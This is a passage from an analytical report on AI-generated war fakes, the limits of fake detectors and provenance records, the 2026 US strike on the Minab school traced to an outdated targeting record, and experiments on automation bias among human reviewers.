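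### The Iran war of 2026

The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 produced far more AI fakes. The New York Times identified over 110 different ones in two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Together they reached millions of people.

One of these fakes reached the president. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and images of a burning ship spread online. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) quotes Trump saying he called a general to ask why the carrier looked "like it's burning down". By Trump's account, the general said it wasn't burning and nobody had fired a bullet at it. The Decoder, however, reports that the US said an attack had failed, so the correction left some doubt about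 what had happened.

Trump told this story on 16 March without saying when he had made the call. Fact-checkers had examined the footage two weeks earlier. PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim false and cited another site's finding, dated 1 March, that one video came from an old game. If Trump's account is accurate, he checked as a careful duty officer would, by asking someone with access to the ship. There is no sign that he ordered anything because of the images. But he could make that call because the ship was American, and he would have had nobody to call about an image of an Iranian ship on fire.

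Fakes also appeared in satellite imagery, which analysts use to check other evidence. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, published a satellite image of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* reports that researchers found it was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the year before. Accounts posing as open-source investigators, who analyse public imagery, passed off similar pictures as their own findings.

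Genuine satellite images were harder to get at the time. Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company, extended its delay on releasing high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said they had not acted on government orders. Armed forces with satellites could still check images against their own, but journalists and smaller governments lost an independent source.

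The newsrooms that had used SalamPix pictures removed them in March, after agencies and other media warned about them. Publishing the pictures was an editorial decision, and no public record connects a military or diplomatic decision to a fake from this war. The lack of such a record offers limited reassurance because governments rarely publish what their leaders saw before they acted.

### How well software and people detect fakes

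Most detectors give each item a score for how likely it is to be fake. Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*VendorBench-100* (2026) describes results outside the laboratory as "consistently discouraging". Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, gathered images, audio and video that users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Nine open-source detectors that had AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos from social media, and no academic or government tool had an AUC above 0.75. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on their fake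 crisis clips, and AUCs that had ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 on public test sets fell to averages of 0.44 to 0.57.

Part of the fall may come from careless use of the tools. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, adjusted the settings of one open-source method and raised its accuracy on the 2024 material from 63% to 81%, about level with the best commercial image detector. But Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors get steadily worse at recognising AI images as the generators improve, so a good score on fakes from 2024 soon goes out of date.

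A detector's positive and negative results also deserve different amounts of trust. The best commercial image detector that Chandra and colleagues tested caught 71% of fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1% of genuine images, so a flag was strong evidence. A clean result was much weaker evidence, because an image with an even chance of being fake beforehand still had about a 23% chance after the detector passed it. The test also left out images without realistic human faces, so its results are weak evidence of how well the detector would judge a picture of smoke over a building.

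Reposting makes detection harder still. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) explains that each round of sharing can distort an image further and damage the faint statistical patterns that detectors use. When Liang and colleagues simulated how videos spread on social media, the average share of fakes that a group of specially trained AI models recognised fell from 46% to 1.4%. An analyst who has only a reposted copy should therefore look for the earliest version before running a detector, and should give almost no weight to a result that finds no sign of fakery.

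Untrained viewers do little better than chance at telling real clips from AI-generated ones. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips. The viewers judged 60% of the clips correctly. They accepted 64% of the real clips as real, but also 57% of the clips that AI had generated from a text description. For fakes of that kind, a viewer's judgment that a clip is real has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.57, or about 1.1, so it barely changes the odds that the clip is real.

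Adding a human viewer to a detector may not help much either, because both tend to fail on the same clips. In Liang and colleagues' tests, all five human reviewers judged 633 of the AI videos to be real. On these, Google's Gemini model had a balanced accuracy of about 55%, where guessing gives 50%, and the seven conventional detectors had an average AUC of 0.475. Trained analysts appear to do much better. Chandra and colleagues estimate that they are right at least 90% of the time, but infer this from how often their own labellers agreed. Those labellers also searched for the original source of each item, which probably helped them more than skill at spotting fakes by eye.

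### When real evidence looks fake

Distrusting footage also causes errors. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers called 36% of the real clips AI-generated. Suppose an officer with the same error rates receives 100 clips, of which 10 are AI videos made from text. He would reject about 4 of the fakes and 32 of the real clips, so nearly nine in ten of the clips he rejected would be real. If the real clips showed an attack on his own side, he would have rejected more than a third of the genuine evidence for it.

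During the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, some users claimed that a photograph of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that the photograph was genuine and came from Tehran. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that in 2026 Grok told users that real images connected with the school strike in Minab came from Jakarta, and gave other users a different answer about the same images. Grok also identified an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel as real.

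A fake picture can accompany a real event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that an image that appeared to show parents burying children killed in the Minab strike was fake. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, had shared it. But satellite images showed strikes and burn marks around the school. Disproving a picture should return the estimated likelihood of the event to what it was before the picture appeared, but people who have just caught a fake tend to dismiss the event as well.

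Anyone embarrassed by genuine footage can dismiss it as AI-generated, but that accusation needs its own evidence. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Trump accused Iran of showing "kamikaze boats" that do not exist. An analyst checking that claim would need to look for the boats themselves, because running the footage through an AI detector could not settle whether Iran had any.

### What provenance records prove

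Another approach is to prove that genuine material is genuine. When a camera with signed capture takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. C2PA, an industry standard, lets editing software add its own signed entries, so a file can carry a history of its edits.

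A valid digital signature proves that a file has not changed since a device or program holding the signing key signed it. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone can point a camera that signs its files at a screen or a staged explosion. The recorded time and place are only as reliable as the device's clock and position signal, and armed forces often jam or fake position signals in war zones. The signed record also doesn't cover a caption that someone adds later.

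Most pictures lose their provenance record on the way to an analyst because social media platforms strip it along with the other metadata. The platforms also recompress the file, so the original signature no longer matches. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) attributes the lack of usable provenance on many real-world items to this stripping and to slow adoption. Watermarks are signals embedded in the image itself, so they don't depend on attached data, but they appear only in images from generators whose makers add them.

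A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a picture is genuine. Suppose 2% of genuine pictures reach an analyst with a valid signature and no fakes do. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which barely changes the odds that the picture is genuine. Someone used to cameras that sign their pictures may still take an unsigned one for a fake, while Lin and colleagues warn that when platforms label AI content, users may trust whatever has no label.

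Provenance records are most useful where one organisation controls footage all the way from the camera to the analyst. An army could issue its units cameras that sign their files and have them send the originals over its own network. A missing signature would then be a reason for suspicion. The army can't require this of a resident with an old phone, who may have the only footage.

### Human reporting from the ground

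Krohley proposes grounding military AI in what people observe first-hand. He expects the armed forces to use AI agents to detect and counter fakes, but thinks this won't be enough. He wants soldiers in the field to write structured analyses in a consistent format and feed them directly into the AI systems. Today, the army treats these soldiers as sensors that collect data for others to interpret. Academics would deploy alongside front-line units and help with the analysis. Krohley runs a consultancy called FrontLine Advisory, and his article offers no trial results or costs.

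The record doesn't quite support his strongest claim, that human observation is "the only reliable way to cut through the noise". During an attack on Niamey airport in Niger, photographs of a burning passenger terminal spread online, and according to Dawn, Vantor's satellite imagery helped show that they were fake. Still, people can report what satellite images can't show, such as who was in a building or whether the ambulances carried anyone away.

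Coverage is the hardest problem. The United States can station observers where it has troops or willing partners, but many alerts concern places where it has neither, including most of Iran in 2026. A network of observers takes years to build, so it has to be in place before anyone knows where the next crisis will be. A deceiver who knows roughly where the observers are can fabricate an event somewhere else.

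How quickly an officer can get an answer depends on the question. A person already at the site can answer a phone in minutes, as the Arlington fire department showed, but one who must cross a city under bombardment may need a day. A structured analysis takes even longer. Krohley mainly wants such analyses to explain how a society works and how it will react to military action, which staff can prepare in advance. An analysis of which militias operate near a base, and how often they make empty claims, would give an officer a better starting estimate when an alert arrives, even if nobody could reach the scene in time.

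The danger to informants grows with the value of what they send. A resident who photographs a strike site and sends the picture to a foreign army risks arrest or death, and reporting on a regular schedule makes him easier to find. If one AI system stores many such reports, a single breach could expose a whole network of informants. Removing names and exact positions lowers the risk but makes it harder to tell whether two reports come from the same person. Some informants will reasonably refuse to go and look, and their silence then doesn't indicate whether the event happened.

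Informants also lie, whether for money, to settle a feud, or because the other side has caught and turned them. In the earlier example, the duty officer's second source raised the probability of an attack from 8.7% to 81%. Suppose instead that one informant in ten works for the deceiver and confirms whatever the officer asks about. The rate of false confirmations rises from 2% to about 12%, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 7.7, and the same confirmation raises the probability to only 42%.

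A consistent format may make fabricated reports harder to detect, because a lie typed into the standard fields looks like an honest report, and the hesitation or odd detail that might have alerted an experienced handler disappears. Handlers can test informants with questions whose answers they already know, and can use informants who were recruited separately and don't know one another. They would also need to attach each informant's record of right and wrong reports to every new report from that informant. Otherwise the AI system would treat a planted informant's report as ground truth and use it to judge everything else.

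## Checking that a target record is still true

An old record can mislead a targeting staff even when nobody is trying to deceive them. If a barracks has become a school since an analyst wrote its database entry, the entry will look the same, so the staff have to look for the error.

### From database entry to launch

A fixed site usually becomes a potential target years before any war, when an analyst enters its location and function in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, is responsible for this 1980s system, which often relies on manual input. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says that the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative database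 for both target lists and no-strike lists. No-strike lists name protected places such as schools and hospitals, so one wrong label in MIDB can put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

When an operation approaches, planners at the regional command, which for Iran was US Central Command (Centcom), choose candidates from these records. In the next stage, vetting, reviewers assess whether the intelligence behind each candidate is accurate. They look at any new imagery and at disagreements about what the site is. The revised doctrine calls vetting an "optional process" that the commander may start once there is a target list. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets before it attacked Iran.

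The next step is validation, which the 2013 edition of Joint Publication 3-60, the main US manual on targeting, describes as a check of the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Whether a building passes depends on its function, so validation can be no more reliable than the evidence about that function.

Staff also estimate civilian harm by working out how far the blast of a chosen weapon would reach and looking for homes, schools and other protected places within that distance. This works well for a school beside a barracks but badly for a school that the database lists as the barracks, because staff look for civilians around the building and have little reason to expect them inside. Lawyers then review the proposed strike and a commander approves it, usually based on facts from the earlier stages.

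According to Semafor, reviewers normally check targets one last time in the 24 to 48 hours before launch. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images in fine detail. But a reviewer who has only the old image won't see an anomaly and so has no reason to ask. The crew of a ship that fires a cruise missile can't catch the error either, because they fire at coordinates and don't see the building.

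Only vetting and the last look are likely to produce new evidence about the site itself. A target can pass the other stages without any new information, so several signatures may all depend on one entry.

### Confidence and age

A record can carry high confidence and still be out of date, because confidence describes how good the evidence was when the analyst assessed it. Suppose an analyst was 98% sure ten years ago that a building was a naval office, and that 1% of such buildings change use each year. The chance that the label is still right is 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 89%. Among 1,000 such records, about 114 would now be wrong, compared with 20 at the start, and all would still show high confidence. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody seems to have published a real figure.

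A target record's age can be measured from its last edit, its newest image, or the last time an analyst judged what the site was for. A record can be recent by one of these measures and very old by another. The date of the analyst's judgment matters most for a building, because an office can become a school without changing shape. A ten-year-old record is more likely to be right for an airfield than for a building, since runways are hard to put to another use.

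Software can also report high confidence when its accuracy is low. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A general blamed the training data.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the school and the base shared a compound in satellite images from 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's later investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), says the work on the walls and entrances appears to have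 finished by 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Even if the work finished as late as 2017, the school had been walled off from the base for more than eight years when the missiles hit.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes. In 2019, while examining possible future targets, the analyst wrote a remark about the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to Bloomberg's June report in the Los Angeles Times. The tool had no link to MIDB, and the information never reached commanders. Bloomberg cites an earlier New York Times report that the analyst told one other person. Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. It was a known weakness that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no connection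 to the authoritative database.

The school was also easy to find in public sources. It had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The Greek outlet LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), which relays a CNN report, mentions images from December 2025 showing dozens of people playing in the schoolyard.

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The New Indian Express (2026), summarising Bloomberg, says that the Pentagon had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations collapsed. Planners entered the Minab site in the Maven Smart System still labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility", and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.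 US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and Bloomberg's sources say that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. SAN, citing ProPublica, reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts. The officials also blamed a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review had become routine but was never mandatory, and Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. It plausibly could have, since a map of civilian life near the base should include a school with its own website. But one person could not have drawn such maps for 1,000 targets in a few days.

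The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike list, according to Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. According to Truthout's opinion article *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general also raised concerns in May about how the department was carrying out its civilian-harm duties.

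The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to AP's reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab then called parents, asking them to pick up their children. One father had driven his son away about ten minutes before he heard the explosions. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, but AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

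### Counting the dead

Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so outsiders have had trouble checking the death toll. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), cites figures from Iranian state media. Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) cites figures from Iranian officials, and DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites figures from the prosecutor in Minab. SAN reports Amnesty International's count, and AP reports the count by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm.

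| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials | More than 175 | No separate figure |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 named |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Airwars has the best-supported count because it identified 157 of the dead by name. The children it identified were all 13 or younger. Amnesty's figures match the prosecutor's exactly, so they may not be independent. The prosecutor's total includes a teacher's unborn child.

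These reports use the number 168 in two ways. AP says that state media soon gave 168 as the total death toll, and Iran's footballers wore the number on pins at the World Cup. CNN reports 168 children killed, plus 14 adults. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children and then counted the teachers twice, though no published account confirms this.

### Who or what failed

CNN published its main report on the causes on 7 July. Aydogan (2026, for the Turkish agency Anadolu), SAN, LiFO and Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* all retell it, so they count as one source. CNN's three informants said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian sites was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list. Two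 of the three said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

| Account | Whose word it rests on | What failed | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, July | Three anonymous sources who knew how the decisions were made | Senior commanders set aside warnings about stale records | It displayed the warnings |
| Bloomberg, June and September | Anonymous officials in the Pentagon inquiry, and others | An old record, rushed planning, no civilian-harm review and too much reliance on AI | Staff expected Maven to flag old data |
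| Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or left the school out of the database | AI was not to blame and would probably have avoided the error |
| Palantir, September | A company spokesperson | Nothing in its own product | It is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it |

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true, although The New Indian Express reports from Bloomberg's investigation that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. An officer can see a warning about a record's age and still trust its label. The warning may also have appeared only to those who built the list. Once a senior officer had overridden it, later reviewers may have seen an approved target with a high-confidence description and no sign of the override. Neither outlet reports whether the warning stayed with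 the record.

Bloomberg could not find out why some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If they believed that it did, they would have taken the absence of a flag as evidence that the record was sound, but a system that never checks for old data raises no flag whether or not the record is current. This reliance on Maven looks like automation bias, though the staff may also have heard about the warnings in the other platform and assumed that Maven passed them on.

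Palantir has a commercial interest in its denial, but two people familiar with the contracts agree that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. They also said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says. So Palantir could be right about its obligations even if Centcom's staff relied on a check that did not exist. The denial doesn't address what anyone told those staff about Maven's limits.

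Semafor published its account on 18 March, before the inquiry had submitted its findings. Its central point has held up, since people wrote the record and failed to correct it. But that explains only where the error began, while Bloomberg's sources also describe how it survived, and both explanations can be true. Semafor adds that a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented the strike. That is probably right, but somebody had to order the search or build it into the software, and no account reports that Maven flagged the school.

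Public figures on Maven's accuracy don't settle the matter either. Military Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for software that changes so quickly, and they measure object recognition. A program could recognise every building in Minab and still attach the wrong function to one of them.

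The same article reports that Maven uses Claude, an Anthropic language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Semafor describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. If Military Times is right, a lawyer may start with a draft written as if the database label were correct, which would make the legal review less likely to catch a wrong label.

All the officials in these accounts are anonymous, and they may have reasons to shift blame, since DIA maintains the database and Centcom's commanders approved the targets. The same people may also have spoken to both CNN and Bloomberg. Anyone can check whether the record was out of date by comparing the satellite images, but the claim that commanders overrode a warning depends on CNN's three sources.

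### The unpublished inquiry

According to Cohen, the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate inquiry, under an officer from outside Centcom, was meant to replace it.

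The officer submitted his findings to Centcom in April. Centcom restricted access to the interviews to a few officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. Centcom's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. That may fairly describe the wider site, but the school was walled off, and being next to a missile base did not make it a military building.

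In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump acknowledged in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

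By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the inquiry as all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still called it ongoing. The difference may matter legally because a House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days from completion to hand over the report, and that period would not start while the Pentagon considers the inquiry unfinished. A Senate bill would avoid this problem by limiting Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel budget until he submits the unredacted investigations, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

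The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) still described the report as unpublished eight months after the strike, and there was no sign of it in early December. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

### What changed in Maven and in target review

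The armed forces have come to depend on Maven more since the strike. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter of 9 March that made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. With everyone on one system, fewer remarks are lost in separate tools, but a wrong label reaches more people at once.

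Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

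These changes address the right problem, because automatically comparing the Minab entry with public maps, the school's website and a recent image would have given three separate reasons to flag it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. We also don't know how many outdated records the software still passes. Centcom could measure this by running the new checks on sites whose use is known to have changed, with the old labels left in place.

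Maven still can't correct MIDB, the authoritative database, by itself. If it flags a building as a probable school, MIDB will continue to list the building as a naval facility until someone with authority over the record changes it. Anyone who draws up a list from MIDB without going through Maven will get the old label. This could repeat what happened in 2019, when an analyst's correct observation in one system never reached the system that contained the error.

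Letting software rewrite the record is risky because some of its flags will be wrong, and each wrong correction would mislead every later user. An enemy could also corrupt the record by putting up a website that places an imaginary school inside a real missile base. It would be safer to send each flag to a named analyst at DIA, block the strike until that analyst decides, and enter the decision in MIDB with its date and evidence. Bloomberg's reporting doesn't show that the new procedures do this.

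Replacing the database, MIDB, might make corrections easier. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in it. The Pentagon plans to move to MARS, which automates more of the work, but the move is years behind schedule. The revised doctrine states that targeting takes place in many locations at once and that no single system connects them.

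### What an age limit would have caught

One possible remedy is to keep any record over a set age off strike lists until an analyst has checked it again. CNN's account suggests that the platform already had something close to this, but that it gave a warning a senior officer could override. A limit would have helped at Minab only if it had blocked the target.

For the Minab site, what the limit measures matters more than how long it is. The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, while CNN's sources said much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Both reports could be true of the site if its image dated from about 2019 and the judgment that it was a naval facility was older. A five-year limit on the age of either would then have stopped the record. A limit based on the building's last review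 might have let it through, because reviewers had looked at the building several times since 2019 without correcting the label.

An analyst could perhaps have found the error without a new picture by looking again at one from 2019, which would already have shown the wall, the separate entrance and the football pitch.

The analyst time required can only be estimated roughly. Suppose a command keeps 10,000 fixed sites on file, a full re-check of one site takes eight hours, and an analyst works 1,800 hours a year. Suppose also that 1% of sites change use each year and that a re-check always detects a change.

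| Maximum age | Re-checks a year | Analyst hours a year | Full-time analysts | Outdated entries at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | 80,000 | 44 | 50 |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 40,000 | 22 | 100 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 16,000 | 9 | 250 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 490 |

On these assumptions, a two-year limit would need about 22 analysts, which is modest for a command that planned to hit 1,000 targets in a day. But if each re-check missed half the changes, there would be three times as many outdated entries. The reviews at Minab suggest that such misses happen.

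The eight-hour assumption may also be far too low. Starting in 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff refreshed several thousand outdated targets there. Bloomberg reports that the work took more than a year and required new satellite images and other intelligence. The number of staff isn't public. If 100 analysts spent a full year on 3,000 targets, each target took 60 hours. At that rate, checking 10,000 sites every two years would take about 167 analysts.

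The work takes much longer if it is left until a war is close. Suppose half of the 1,000 targets for the first day were over the limit, and Centcom had 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Checking those 500 would take nearly a week at eight hours per target, or 50 days at 60 hours per target.

A quicker first check would save much of this time. An analyst could spend an hour comparing the newest image with the old one and searching public maps for the site. The 50 analysts could do this for all 500 targets in less than a day. If 50 of the sites then needed the full eight hours, the whole job would take about a day and a half. This check would miss a change that left no visible or public trace, but it could have identified the school, which had painted walls, a pitch and a website.

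A strict limit would also delay action on many real military targets. If the 500 records were all ten years old and 1% of sites changed use each year, about 48 sites would have changed. The limit would delay action on roughly nine unchanged targets for each one that had changed, and some of the changed sites would have gone from one military use to another. For a mobile missile launcher, a two-day delay may mean losing the target.

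Aydogan, relaying CNN, reports that analysts updated the records for mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for finding launchers, but it left the buildings largely unchecked when the strikes began. Buildings don't move, so Centcom could have taken the unchecked ones off the first day's list and reconsidered them after an analyst had checked them.

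## What a human or a second model adds as reviewer

Sending a doubtful record to another reviewer helps only if that reviewer can find the error. This requires evidence that the machine didn't use, or a better reading of the evidence it did use. The reviewer also needs time to look, the competence to understand the evidence, and the power to stop the action. At Minab, reviewers looked at the school building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database.

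A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary adds very little. The detector in the earlier example raises 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are true. If every alert reaches the duty officer as the same line of text, "fatal attack on base, high confidence", he can't tell the true ones from the false ones. If he approves nine in ten, he lets through about 86 true alerts and 899 false ones, and the share of true alerts is still 8.7%.

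An officer who sees only the machine's summary is equally likely to approve a given summary whether or not the event took place, so his approval adds no evidence (it has a likelihood ratio of one). His review can add evidence if he has information the system lacked, such as that the base closed last year, or if the summary contradicts itself. When Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983, he relied on his own idea of what a real attack would look like.

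### What the experiments measured

Psychologists first studied automation bias in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a flying task with gauges that were always right, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. Researchers call it an omission error when someone misses an event because the machine gave no prompt, and a commission error when someone follows a wrong prompt.

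In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported, and all of them shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered a supporting signal that had never appeared. A reviewer who is asked what he checked may therefore sincerely describe a check he never made.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the advice was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

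Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question using a military task and about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. In most rounds, they then received an opinion from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The opinion was randomly right or wrong.

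Participants changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They may be right, but a changed answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little skill at the task to rely on instead of the advice.

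The best evidence on military users comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. The estimate adjusts for the cadets' better practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of military training from other differences, such as the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training caused the gap.

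They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice as often as civilians did, in about 44% of rounds. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because the study counts anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The comparison seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, since it covers 516 rounds, about the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice. The 8.3% may likewise be too low, because a cadet who had made the same mistake as the AI had no correct answer to give up.

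Only some of this transfers to real operations. The cadets were not yet officers, their mistakes had no consequences, and everything they needed was in the picture. The advice was also wrong half the time, whereas an armed force would presumably field a system only if it were right much more often. Higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more such errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who relies on a good system for months may well follow its rare mistakes more often than the cadets followed wrong advice. The experiment also did not test omission errors.

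### Four failures with people in charge

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes had about seven minutes between the Iranian airliner's take-off and the missile launch, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

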